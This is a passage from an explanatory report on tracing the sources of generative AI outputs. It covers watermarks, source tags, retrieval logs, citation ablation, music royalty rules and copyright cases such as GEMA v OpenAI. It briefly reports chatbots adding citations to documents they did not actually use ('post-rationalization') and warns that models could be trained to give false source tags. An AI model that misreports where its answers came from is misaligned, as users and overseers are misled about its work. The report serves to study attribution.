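Some researchers have tried to make a watermark identify the training source as well. In *ProMark* (2024), Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues divided the training images into groups, such as the works of one artist or pictures of one kind of object. They gave each group a code of 160 ones and zeros, added it to the group's images as a faint pattern, and trained diffusion models on the marked images. A decoder attributes a new picture by reading the pattern in it and picking the group with the closest code.

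In a test with 23 artists, ProMark identified the right artist 97% of the time, compared with 78% for the best similarity method. But this test started with real pictures to which the researchers had already added the right pattern, so the model only had to keep or restore it while removing noise. A second test used new pictures, requested by category from a model with 1,000 categories. ProMark picked the requested category for 87% of them, compared with 50% for the best similarity method. With 65,536 groups of 24 images each, ProMark's accuracy on marked real pictures was still 82%.

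Training on marked images was not enough for the models to learn the patterns, so Asnani and colleagues had to add a second training objective that penalized the model whenever the decoder read the wrong code. Without this objective, accuracy on one collection fell from 100% to 2%.

Asnani and colleagues describe ProMark as causal attribution, in contrast to methods based on similarity. The pattern has a known cause, because only one group's images carried it, but the rest of the picture may have a different cause. Suppose a developer gives the illustrator's harbour drawings their own pattern, and the model adds that pattern to a new harbour picture. If the developer removes her drawings and retrains, the pattern will disappear, since nothing else in the data could have taught it. The harbour may still look exactly the same, because the model can learn to draw it from other people's pictures.

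So the pattern proves that her marked drawings were in the training data and that the model associates them with this kind of picture. To find out whether the picture depended on them, the developer would have to ignore the pattern and compare the visible pictures before and after the removal.

WASA, which Jingtan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to text. It marks each data provider's training texts with a different string of invisible characters and trains the model to include the right string in its answers. These characters are easily lost when someone copies or cleans up a text. Wang and colleagues found that they could usually recover the right provider by feeding the cleaned text back into the model. This makes WASA more robust, but it also means the model can predict the provider from the words alone.

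A text watermark can also pass from one model to another without any extra training objective. A model trained on watermarked text may slightly prefer the words that the watermark favours. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues called this effect radioactivity. With access to the new model's weights, they could detect it with a p-value below 1 in 100,000 even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

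Such a weak preference is detectable only in a large amount of text. If 51% of a model's tokens are favoured instead of 50%, a sample of 200 tokens has an expected z of 0.3, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 100,000 tokens, the same 1% excess gives

z = (51,000 − 50,000) / √25,000 ≈ 6.3

This would be strong evidence that the model had trained on text from the watermarked system. It wouldn't show which texts the developer had used or whether any of them influenced a particular answer. For music, Morreale and colleagues excluded such methods because recent research had found serious limitations in audio watermarks.

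### DebugLM: a model trained to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, train a model to output a tag identifying the source instead of relying on hidden patterns. They give each training dataset its own tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. They then train the model on every example both as an ordinary question and answer and with a special debugging token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later puts the debugging token before a question, the model outputs an answer followed by a tag.

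The researchers trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on five datasets and tested them on held-out questions. The tag named the right dataset for about 96% of answers, averaged over the datasets. However, a separate model with only 1 billion parameters, trained to guess the dataset from the finished answer, was right about 98% of the time. Comparing the longest sequence of words that an answer shared with texts in each dataset identified the right one 94% of the time.

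A tag counts as right if it matches the dataset the test question came from, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the tag draws on any knowledge of how the model learned the answer. The paper also reports how well both models answered the questions before this training, so the tags can be compared with a rough measure of influence. The table gives the figures for one of the models, Qwen-3-8B.

| Dataset | Good answers before training | Good answers after training | Correct tags |
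|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (invented authors) | 8% | 97% | 92% |
| ChatDoctor (medical questions) | 13% | 90% | 98% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 14% | 88% | 90% |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 77% | 78% | 100% |

Qwen could already answer most of the WMDP questions, and training on that dataset improved its accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet it tagged WMDP as the source every time. The tags were less accurate for TOFU, which is about invented authors and so must have been the source of many correct answers. Llama-3-8B gained about nine points on WMDP and also tagged it every time. These gains are averages, and training may have corrected some WMDP answers while making others wrong. Still, the results fit the view that the model predicts which dataset a question belongs to, whether or not that dataset affected the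 answer.

Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect more than style. They turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions and told the model to answer with a single letter. DebugLM still usually gave the right tag, while the methods that matched answers to datasets failed, sometimes on nearly every question. But those methods had only the letter, which contains almost no information about its source, and DebugLM also had the question. A fair comparison would give the other methods the question too.

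The researchers also wrote new questions about TOFU's invented authors that combined facts from separate training examples, and the tags were correct every time. This shows that the model had associated the facts with the dataset and that the tags didn't depend on the original wording. These answers are better evidence than the one-letter answers, because the model could only have learned the facts from TOFU. But the researchers could tell this because the facts were invented. The tag would have been just as correct if the model had already learned the answer from other data.

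When an answer needed facts from two sources, both models named the correct two in more than 99% of cases. But the test was lenient. The researchers generated ten tagged answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere among them, even alongside wrong ones.

DebugLM can help a developer decide which dataset to inspect after a bad answer. The developer can also tell the model to refuse questions connected with a given dataset. The model refused nearly all such questions in the experiments, but refusing doesn't remove the dataset's influence from the weights. To use a tag as evidence that a dataset caused an answer, the developer would have to retrain the model without that dataset and check whether the answer changes.

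A developer can't add the method to a finished model without further training. The most fine-grained test used 199 tags, one for each invented author, and Mo and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

### What a retrieval log proves

A system that looks up documents while it answers can keep a much simpler record. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro, 2026) proposes a standard way for AI systems to request creators' work and log every request. Each entry records who asked, what they received, when, and under which licence. The protocol withholds the content if the entry can't be written. A fingerprint of the content lets someone check later whether it has changed.

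A log of the documents sent to a model is strong evidence of access. It shows that a given document went to a given system at a given time, which no similarity search can establish. But the log ends when the document reaches the model, so it doesn't show whether the model based its whole answer on that document, based it on another one, or ignored everything it received.

The difference matters because Panchigar and colleagues want to divide revenue according to the log. A creator's weight is the sum, over all requests, of the size of the content in bytes times a factor for the type of request. The creator's payment is then

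share = R × (creator's weight) / (sum of all creators' weights)

where R is the money available. Suppose a chatbot fetches a 40,000-byte essay that turns out to be irrelevant and a 400-byte note that contains the answer. If the type of request is the same and there is $101 to distribute, the essayist gets $100 and the author of the note gets $1. Panchigar and colleagues describe this as payment for consumption, and it is accurate as a measure of what the system downloaded. It doesn't measure contribution to the answer.

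### Whether a cited document played a part

Many chatbots add citations to their answers, which seem to show which of the retrieved documents the model used. But the model may have added a correct citation to an answer it already knew from training, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Even a log confirming that the model received the cited document can't rule this out. The highest rate they found in one experiment was 57%, which doesn't apply to chatbots in general.

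An investigator can test what part a cited document played in an answer by changing the prompt and generating the answer again. For example, a chatbot might receive several documents, answer that a harbour's breakwater dates from 1874, and cite a town history.

| Change to the prompt | New answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the town history | The model doesn't know | The answer depended on the town history |
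| Delete the town history | 1874 | The model can also get the date from another document or from its training |
| Delete all the documents | 1874 | The model learned the date in training |
| Change the date in the town history to 1891 | 1891 | The model took the date from the town history |
| Change the date in the town history to 1891 | 1874 | The model relied on something else |

Deleting a document and editing it can give results that seem to conflict. The model may still answer 1874 after the town history is deleted, but answer 1891 when the town history is edited to give that date. In that case the model used the document but didn't need it. Deletion alone wouldn't show that use, for the same reason that removing one of two interchangeable photographs from the training data doesn't change a generated picture.

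The investigator should run each version several times, because the answer may vary by chance. If the chatbot gives the date 1874 in 19 of 20 runs with the town history and 6 of 20 without it, the document raised the frequency of that answer by 65 percentage points. If an AI agent searches several times, deleting an early document may change its later searches, so the investigator has to decide whether to let it search again or give it the same later documents as before.

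Deleting documents one at a time also misses combinations. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes random sets of sentences from the prompt and measures how the probability of the original answer changes. It then fits a linear formula in which each sentence has a weight:

predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The score measures how likely the original answer is, xᵢ is 1 if sentence i is still in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and b is the score with no sentences. A large wᵢ means the answer is much more likely when the model can read sentence i. A few dozen random deletions are often enough, even for a long prompt. But the formula adds up separate effects, so it can be wrong when two sentences matter only together.

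Two follow-ups from 2025 build on such deletions. SelfCite, by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues, trains a model to choose better citations. It rewards a citation if the answer becomes less likely without the cited sentences and stays likely when the model has only those sentences. AT2, also by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns from deletion tests how to estimate a passage's effect from the model's attention weights, which control how much each earlier token feeds into the next one. It can then score new answers without deleting anything. This takes much less computation, but the scores are again estimates, so an investigator should check the important ones by deletion.

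These tests cover only what was in the prompt. They can show that the model didn't need the town history, but they can't identify the training text it learned the date from.

### Crediting the recordings behind a song

The Sony AI proposal from Morreale and colleagues applies the same idea to music. It separates the model's training recordings from a catalogue of recordings that users can choose as references. A user picks one or more songs from the catalogue, and the model takes an encoded version of them as input when it generates a new track. The system credits and pays only the people behind the chosen songs.

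The user can also choose what to take from each song, such as the guitar sound from one and the vocals from another. Before generating, the system checks whether the rights holders have agreed to that use. A musician might allow the model to imitate a whole song but not its individual elements, or allow private use but not commercial release.

Users who don't know which song to choose can describe what they want, and the system uses similarity retrieval to suggest songs for them to choose from. A poor match here does much less harm than one in a search for the sources of a finished track, because the user can reject it and credit is based on the songs the model actually received.

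Morreale and colleagues call the link between the chosen songs and the output certain. The system's records can show with certainty which songs went in, but not how much each one shaped the output. If a user chooses three songs, the output might draw heavily on one and hardly at all on the other two. VampNet, the music generator that Barnett and colleagues studied, also started from a recorded clip, and its output was on average no more similar to that clip than two random training clips were to each other.

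An operator can test a song's influence on a track in much the same way as a document's, by generating the track again with the same noise but without that song and seeing how much the track changes. This requires no retraining. The operator needs the test if it promises to pay according to influence, but not if it pays equally for every chosen song, because then the payment is for being chosen.

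The design also leaves out everyone whose music only trained the model. A model that can follow a reference song has already learned from other recordings what a guitar sounds like and how a melody develops. If the user specifies only the vocals, the rest of the track may come entirely from this training, unless the system picks more reference songs to fill the gaps. Morreale and colleagues consider influence from training an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, they suggest paying those musicians a flat rate or using existing estimates, though these are uncertain. They add that discussions of attribution have mostly overlooked the separate networks that encode the audio or connect it with text, which also learned from people's work.

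## How users, courts and royalty schemes read a match

Most people who see a match never run these tests. A listener sees an artist's name next to a generated song, an accountant gets a percentage, and a judge gets two texts to compare. Each has to decide what the match means, and money or liability can depend on the answer.

### Similar songs beside a generated one

AI-tribution is a tool that shows users of a music generator which training songs are most similar to the piece they just made, along with material about those songs and their artists. In *AI-tribution*, Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) tested it with 26 musicians, media makers and ordinary listeners in 30-minute sessions, to see how people react when an output repeats memorized music, when it only resembles a training song, and when it resembles none. Music generators rarely produce near-copies, and a participant might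 never have met one by chance, so the researchers staged the experience, although their generator and search tool both worked.

Participants received the tool very favourably. It encouraged them to explore the music related to their outputs, and the three groups used it in different ways. It showed them which training songs sounded most like a piece, information that a music generator normally doesn't provide.

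The tool selects songs by similarity alone, so participants couldn't tell from the matches which songs had affected the output. The paper still calls the songs influences, which encourages users to do the same. In their earlier study of VampNet, Barnett and colleagues stated the underlying assumption that if an output is a copy or near-copy of a training item, that item influenced the model. The assumption is reasonable for a near-copy but much weaker for a song that only sounds similar.

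Because the three situations were staged, the sessions can be used to compare reactions to them but not to estimate how often users would encounter each one. Half an hour is also too short to show whether people keep checking matches once the tool is no longer new. The groups averaged fewer than nine people, so differences between them are only suggestive. To test whether users mistake similarity for influence, researchers could show them a similar song whose removal from the training data had left the output unchanged, and ask what part they think it played.

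### Citations and trust

Experiments with chatbots suggest that a displayed source can persuade people even when it is irrelevant. In 2025, Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations were either relevant or random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, but they had chosen to check, so some may already have been suspicious.

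Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found a similar effect the same year in a randomized experiment with a representative sample of the US population. Links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when they were wrong or invented. Mihran Miroyan and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes in which users chose between two answers from chatbots with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, including citations that didn't support the statements they were attached to. The votes are weaker evidence than the experiment that citations cause the effect, because answers with more citations may also differ in other ways.

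All three studies concern factual answers, so they don't measure how people interpret a match for a song or picture. Checking would probably help less there. A user can open a web page and find that it doesn't support the answer, but a user who plays a matching song will usually hear the resemblance that the search found, and may take it as confirmation that the model used the song.

### Paying for a match

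YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with a database of copyrighted recordings and can direct a video's revenue to the owner of the music in it. Deng, Zhang and Ma (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, point out that the music industry broadly accepts the system despite its false matches and misses. A correct Content ID match means the video contains the recording, but even a correct match for generated music shows only that two pieces are similar, so paying the owner of the matched piece needs further justification.

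Deng and colleagues therefore propose to keep YouTube's way of dividing money but replace the match with influence. A platform would collect its subscription and advertising revenue in pools, count how often people use each generated track, and divide the credit for that use among the training songs. In symbols, this amounts to

payment to song i = R × Σⱼ nⱼwᵢⱼ / Σⱼ nⱼ

where R is the money in the pool, nⱼ is the number of times people use track j, and wᵢⱼ is song i's share of the influence on that track. Suppose listeners play one track 900 times and another 100 times, and a song has 10% of the influence on the first and 50% on the second. The song gets (90 + 50)/1,000, or 14% of the pool.

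A royalty scheme can define a song's influence as the effect of removing it from the training data, and estimate that effect without retraining the model for every song. But the payment formula needs shares that add up to 1, and removal scores don't necessarily do that. Some songs also make an output less likely, so the platform has to decide whether to count them as zero or pay for the size of the effect in either direction.

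The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Sony's system could quantify contributions to a generated song, for example as 30% the Beatles and 10% Queen. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) explains that the underlying paper's unlearning method, which Choi and colleagues tested, scores individual tracks. Turning those scores into percentages for artists requires further choices that the percentages don't show, such as how many tracks to count and how to combine several tracks by one band.

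According to Nikkei, Sony's system uses data from the model if the AI company cooperates, and otherwise compares the output with existing music. The second method is a similarity search. Complete Music Update notes that the methods with and without access to the model gave very different answers in Sony's research, so a musician who receives a figure of "10%" would need to know which method produced it. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* distinguishes "attribution", which means finding the source of an influence, from "recognition", which means finding relationships between songs, such as a shared melody or rhythm.

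Cost is another obstacle. Complete Music Update estimates that renting the computers to trace one generated track, as in Sony's experiment, would cost about $250. A service that generated 1,000 tracks a day would spend $250,000 a day, and a larger training set would cost more to search. The service could trace only a sample of its tracks, but then the payment to a rarely influential artist might depend on which tracks it sampled.

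Several companies already sell attribution to the music industry. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* contrasts services that track influence, including Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse, with LANDR and others that divide money by contribution to the training data. According to SOCAN Magazine, from a Canadian collecting society, Musical AI's technology identifies the songs that most influenced a new piece and gives each a percentage. STIM, the Swedish collecting society, launched an AI licence in 2025 that relies on Sureel to trace outputs. To judge such percentages, a songwriter would need to know how well they predict the results of retraining and which model the company tested them on.

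A scheme like LANDR's doesn't need to explain where individual outputs came from, because it pays people for supplying training data, which the operator can establish from its own records. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) likewise suggests that disclosing the training works would allow compensation for their use to be considered separately from their influence on an output. The weakness is that a recording the model learned nothing from can earn as much as one it learned a great deal from.

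### A hundred units among three artists

Each artist's share depends heavily on the rule for dividing royalties, as an invented example shows. A platform has 100 units to divide for one generated song, and only three artists in its training data could receive a share. The song's similarity to each artist's closest track is 0.50 for Ines, 0.90 for Jonas and 0.60 for Karim.

Suppose the platform has also retrained the model on every combination of the three artists and scored how well each version accounts for the song, from 0 with none of them to 100 with all three. The model needs Ines's music for an unusual chord change, which is worth 20 points. It needs either Jonas's music or Karim's for the rhythm, which is worth the other 80. The training data contains 10 tracks by Ines, 30 by Jonas and 160 by Karim.

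| Rule | Ines | Jonas | Karim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to similarity | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| In proportion to similarity above 0.50 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Closest match only | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| In proportion to the effect of removing each artist alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| In proportion to the number of tracks supplied | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The first two rules use the same similarity scores. An encoder may give even unrelated songs a score of about 0.50, as CLAP did in the VampNet study, so the first rule pays Ines for a resemblance no greater than chance. The second rule corrects for this and leaves her with no share, although she is the only artist the model couldn't replace.

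Removing one artist at a time has the opposite result. The model can learn the rhythm from either Jonas or Karim, so removing one of them changes nothing and Ines gets the whole amount. The Shapley value, which averages over every order of adding the artists, splits the credit for the rhythm equally between Jonas and Karim. This looks fairest if the aim is to pay for what each artist could have taught the model, but it requires eight versions of the model even for three artists.

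People can also exploit each rule. Under the last rule, Karim can earn more by uploading more tracks. Under the Shapley value, he could upload the same music under a second name. The rhythm would then appear to have three sources, each paid 26.7 units, so Karim would collect 53.3 instead of 40, while Jonas would fall to 26.7. Under a rule that pays the closest match, a fourth person could release an imitation of Jonas's track and take his payment if the imitation scored slightly higher. An operator therefore has to identify copies and their owners before calculating shares.

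A faulty method could also send royalties for every output to the same few people. *ARIA* (2026), a set of checks for attribution in music, found that some methods applied to an audio generator returned nearly the same tracks for every output. Someone inspecting a single result might not notice, since the list could look plausible for that song. *ARIA* detects the problem by examining the whole table of scores, which has a row for each output and a column for each training track. If most of the variation follows one common pattern, or a few columns are high throughout, the scores carry little information about individual outputs. On a model of written music, where retraining provided the correct answers, these checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did.

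Even a correct influence score wouldn't show that anyone had infringed copyright. Copyright protects an artist's particular expression but leaves ideas, styles and common musical devices free for others to use. A drummer's feel for rhythm may strongly influence a model without the model copying anything the drummer owns. *ARIA* tries to address this by dividing influence among musical aspects, five for written music and three for audio, so that an expert can see whether the influence involves something copyright might protect.

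McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, says the payment tools make no sense from a copyright standpoint. He allows that this may not matter, because he thinks a court fight over training is too risky for both sides and paying by influence offers a way to settle. That is a fair defence of a contract, since the parties can agree to pay for influence, similarity or anything else they can measure. Corton, in *What does an attribution engine actually do?*, describes a more ambitious system, which would identify the compositions, recordings and styles that shaped an output and pay according to their weight. If a scheme's operators promise this, they have to measure influence well enough to set those payments.

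### Access and similarity in copyright law

In the United States, someone who sues over a copied song must prove that the defendant copied it. Witnesses to copying are rare, so courts can infer it if the defendant had access to the earlier song, meaning a reasonable chance to hear it, and the two songs are similar in ways that suggest copying. The claimant must also show that the defendant took enough protected expression, a test called substantial similarity. Independent creation is a complete defence, however similar the songs are.

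Two cases about pop songs show what access adds to a match. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had copied "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", probably without realizing it. The earlier song had been a hit, so Harrison had almost certainly heard it. Ronald Selle lost his case against the Bee Gees over "How Deep Is Your Love". A jury found for him, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and an appeals court agreed in 1984. Selle had performed his song a few times around Chicago and sent it to eleven companies, but he couldn't show that the Bee Gees ever had a chance to hear it.

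If a model had trained on Selle's song, it would have had access to the song, which would have closed that gap in his case. But access is useful evidence because it normally separates the works a songwriter might have copied from the many she never heard. Complete Music Update reports that Suno, a commercial music generator, trained on nearly all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, which would be tens of millions of recordings. If 40 of them resemble a generated song about equally well, the model had access to all 40, so access gives no reason to choose one over another. The case then depends almost entirely on similarity, so errors in similarity search matter most here.

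Some US courts used to accept weaker similarity in copyright cases when the evidence of access was strong. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the western states abandoned that rule in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", partly because streaming has made access to almost any song easy to show. So in those states, a claimant can't make up for a weak resemblance by proving that a song was in the training data.

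If the training set is secret, the claimant may have to use the similarity itself as evidence that the model had access to the work, and then use that access to argue that the similarity came from copying. This reasoning is sound when the match is too long and unusual to be a coincidence, but it counts the same weak evidence twice when the match is a familiar chord sequence or a typical picture of a harbour.

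The defence of independent creation is also harder to apply to AI output. A songwriter can produce drafts and recordings that show how a melody developed, but an ordinary generator leaves no such record. A developer could make an equivalent defence by showing that neither the song nor any copy of it was in the training data or the prompt. If the song was in the data, the developer might instead argue that the model would have produced the same output without it.

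### The argument from unattributable outputs

Dai and Gifford's finding that single works matter less as training sets grow would support that argument. Dai told Yavuz that a company could remove a copyrighted image, show that the output doesn't change, and use this as an argument against infringement. He also noted the irony that, if training is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." In MIT's announcement, Gifford says that outputs unconnected with any individual training item raise questions about fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying. But he thinks developers should change their models so that they can show an output doesn't derive from one person's work.

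The removal test can't disprove access, because a company can remove an image from its training data only if the image was there. The test can help show whether the output depended on that access. But it can't establish independent creation, which depends on how the output was actually made, because it only shows what another model would have done without the image. Similarly, a songwriter who copied a melody from the radio can't escape liability by proving that she would have thought of it the next day.

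Other copies of the work weaken the argument further. A model may learn a removed work from parodies or photographs of it, as in the example of Hockney's painting, and copying a work through someone else's copy is still copying. A removal test helps the developer only if it also removes every recognizable copy and the similarity remains because of unrelated works.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws a different conclusion from the same research. He told MIT that reliable attribution would reveal whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, but that the paper gives reason to think it will fail for "interesting models". Technologists and courts will therefore need other ways to assess copying. This reading seems better supported. When no single removal from the training data changes a picture, the test hasn't identified a source, and the resemblance remains unexplained.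 A court can look at the length of a match, how unusual its details are, whether the output repeats accidental features such as a misprint, and how the model handles comparable works outside its training data.

Developers copy works before training a model on them, and Yavuz points out that a company could be liable for this copying even if it proved that a particular output was unattributable. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the writers who sued hadn't claimed that its chatbot gave users infringing copies. US judges have reasoned differently about whether training on lawfully obtained works is fair use.

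Some American authorities have also argued that liability need not depend on similarity. *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026) describes substantial similarity as the foundation of infringement law since the mid-nineteenth century. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office suggested that training may infringe even when outputs are not substantially similar to the works used, if the outputs "dilute the market" for such works. A month later the federal judge Vince Chhabria argued along the same lines, though he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of that harm. If this theory prevails, a novelist could win by showing that generated novels displaced hers in the market, and neither a similarity score nor a removal test would decide the case.

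### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court has decided a case largely on matching outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine German authors, including Herbert Grönemeyer and Inga Humpe. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions. The Munich Regional Court upheld most of the claims on 11 November 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

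GEMA and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics (Klos, 2025, *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*). The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the models had memorized them, explaining in its press release that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary of the case, the court was convinced that the lyrics are "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

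This argument uses the same reasoning as an extraction test, but without calculating probabilities. It is strong when the lyrics are long and the model certainly trained on them.

The court also avoided the problem of tracing a memorized text to one of its many copies. GEMA didn't need to know which web page the model had learned the lyrics from, because its rights cover the lyrics wherever they appear. Retraining the model without one of those pages would probably not have changed the output, but that would have been no defence. A website claiming payment as the source of the same output would have needed to trace it to its own page.

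The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics twice, once inside the model and again in its answers. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that an exception for text and data mining covers copies made while preparing training material, but held that it doesn't cover training the model itself. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models, and the prompts were simple. The case would be different if a user had pasted most of a song into the prompt, because the words could then have come from the user.

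Taylor Wessing reports that the court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, which directly concerned attribution. ChatGPT had altered some of the lyrics and still presented them as the authors' work, and GEMA argued that this violated the authors' personality rights. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still before the Higher Regional Court in Munich at the end of July 2026.

### GEMA v Suno

By then GEMA had won again in the lower court, this time against Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using "Forever Young", among others, during development. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists the four kinds of infringement the court found: copying for training in the United States, memorization in the model in Germany, offering the model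 to the public, and the outputs.

The court applied American law to the training in the United States and discussed fair use over 30 pages. It found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions. That finding concerns how Suno obtained the recordings, so it doesn't depend on whether any generated song resembles them.

The finding of memorization depends on outputs. The court reasoned that if people can get a song out of a model, the model contains a copy. It heard about research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also discard some detail and still count as copies. The comparison works for songs that someone has recovered, but not for the rest of the training data. An MP3 file plays back the recording it was made from, while a model may be able to reproduce only a small part of its training data, so recovering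 six songs is no evidence that the model contains any others.

The Freelance points out that the Munich ruling contradicts a British one. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in Getty Images v Stability AI that the weights of Stable Diffusion are not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. But Getty had dropped its claim about copied outputs before the judgment, so the London court didn't consider the kind of match that persuaded the Munich court.

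The Suno ruling isn't final either. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages to the artists, while *KI-Urteil* says that the question of payment isn't finally settled and that Suno must first disclose what it earned.

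## Writing a provenance statement that claims only what was tested

Listeners and judges usually see a match with a short label, such as "source" or "influenced by", and the label affects what they take the match to mean. An operator can prevent much of the confusion with a provenance statement, a short text that explains what the match shows and how the operator tested it.

### What a statement must contain

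A complete statement has seven parts:

1. Which of the five claims the operator is making: resemblance, support, presence in the training data, a causal effect, or the system that made the output. "Source" could mean any of these.
2. Which collection the operator searched, when it was collected, and what it leaves out. The collection may differ from the model's training data or cover only one stage of training.
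3. The unit, the measure of similarity and the cut-off. The operator should also list the other settings it tried, so that it can't publish only the most impressive of ten searches.
4. How often unrelated outputs score as high.
5. Whether the operator tried a removal test or an influence estimate, on which model and training stage, and whether the result agreed with the match. If it tried neither, it should write "not tested", because readers may otherwise assume that someone checked.
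6. How often the method is wrong in cases where the right answer is known.
7. The result, which can be "no source identified".

To find out whether a score is unusual, the operator runs the same search on control outputs that can't have come from the suspected source. For the harbour picture, these could be harbour drawings people made without AI, or pictures from a generator that never trained on the illustrator's work. Each control needs its own search of the whole collection, because a search returns the highest of millions of scores, and almost any such score looks high compared with the score for two random pictures.

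If k of N controls have a closest match that scores at least as high as the one in question, the operator can report (k + 1)/(N + 1), as in the test for memorized passages. With 31 of 200 controls, that is 32/201, or 16%. The statement should also give the number of controls. If no control has a match that scores as high, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% with 200 controls, or about 14% with 20, at the usual 95% confidence level.

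To measure error rates, the operator needs outputs with known sources, such as answers about the invented articles in FakeWiki. It also needs outputs whose source is missing from the collection, for which the correct result is no match. Suppose a tool returns the right source for 90% of outputs that have one in the collection, and returns some source for 10% of outputs that don't. If 100 of 1,000 outputs have a source in the collection, the tool returns 90 right sources and 90 wrong ones. It gives the correct result for 90% of outputs, yet half of the sources it returns are wrong. An operator that can remove sources from its model can also report the false attribution rate.

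An output labelled "No source identified" may still have a source, so the operator should add the reason, for example that nothing passed the cut-off or that many controls scored just as high.

### Wording for each strength of evidence

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A similarity score | "This picture resembles X." | "Based on X" |
| A score that only 1% of controls reach | "This picture resembles X unusually closely. Only 1% of controls had a match this close." | "Copied from X" |
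| A document that agrees with an answer | "X supports this statement." | "The answer came from X." |
| X found in the training data | "The model trained on X." | "X influenced this output." |
| A long, rare passage that was not in the prompt | "The model reproduced text that appears in X and in these other documents." | "The model learned this from X", unless X is the only copy |
| A log of the prompt | "The system received X before it answered." | "The answer is based on X." |
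| An influence estimate that agrees well with retraining | "By this estimate, X affected the output more than 99% of training items did." | "X contributed 10%." |
| A removal that changes no more than unrelated removals do | "The model did not need X to produce this output." | "X had no influence." |
| A removal that clearly changes more than unrelated removals do | "The output would have differed without X." | "X is the source." |

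These wordings make different claims, so they can't all be ranked on a single scale. "Would have differed without X" is the strongest causal wording, but it doesn't mean X was the only source, because removing other items might have changed the output just as much.

### Two statements for the harbour picture

In the case of the harbour picture, the operator of the search tool has only the picture and its own collection. With invented figures, its statement could read:

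> This picture resembles the illustrator's drawing. The drawing is the closest match, with a similarity of 0.91, among 400 million images that the operator gathered from the web up to March 2025, leaving out pictures behind logins and paywalls. A photograph of the same harbour scores 0.90. The search compares whole images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings and reports matches of 0.85 or more. The operator tried no other settings. The operator ran the same search on 200 harbour drawings that people had made without AI, and for 31 of them the closest match scored 0.91 or more. The operator also tested the search on 500 generated pictures that each depended on one known image, and it ranked that image first for 210 of them. After the known images were removed from the collection, the search still reported a match for 180 of the 500. The operator does not know which generator made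 the picture or whether that generator trained on the collected images. The operator did not test whether the generator trained on the drawing or whether the picture would have been different without it. The search does not identify a source for the picture, because matches this close are common for harbour drawings.

Once the illustrator knows which generator made the picture, she can still use this result as a reason to ask the generator's developer whether the drawing was in the training data.

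Suppose the picture came from a small generator that its developer can afford to retrain. After a removal test, the developer could write:

> This picture resembles the illustrator's drawing, which was in the generator's training data, but the generator did not need the drawing to produce the picture. The developer searched all 2 million training images from every stage of training, comparing whole images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, with a cut-off of 0.85. It tried no other settings. The drawing scored 0.91, and the search also found three near-copies of it. For 34 of 200 control drawings, the closest training image scored 0.91 or more. The generation log shows a text prompt and no reference picture. The developer removed the drawing and its near-copies, retrained the generator from the same starting weights, and generated again with the same prompt and noise. The new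 picture has a similarity of 0.98 to the original. In ten other runs, the developer removed four unrelated images each time, and the similarity was between 0.97 and 0.99. To check that the test can detect dependence, the developer removed 50 images that were each the only picture of an invented object, and the test detected a change for 47 of the objects. Other training images may have taught the generator the same features, but the developer did not test them or run an influence estimate. It has not identified a source for the picture.

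The check with invented objects is important because a test that rarely detects dependence would also leave most pictures unchanged. The illustrator now knows that the generator trained on her drawing, which may matter legally whatever the picture looks like.

### How current products describe their matches

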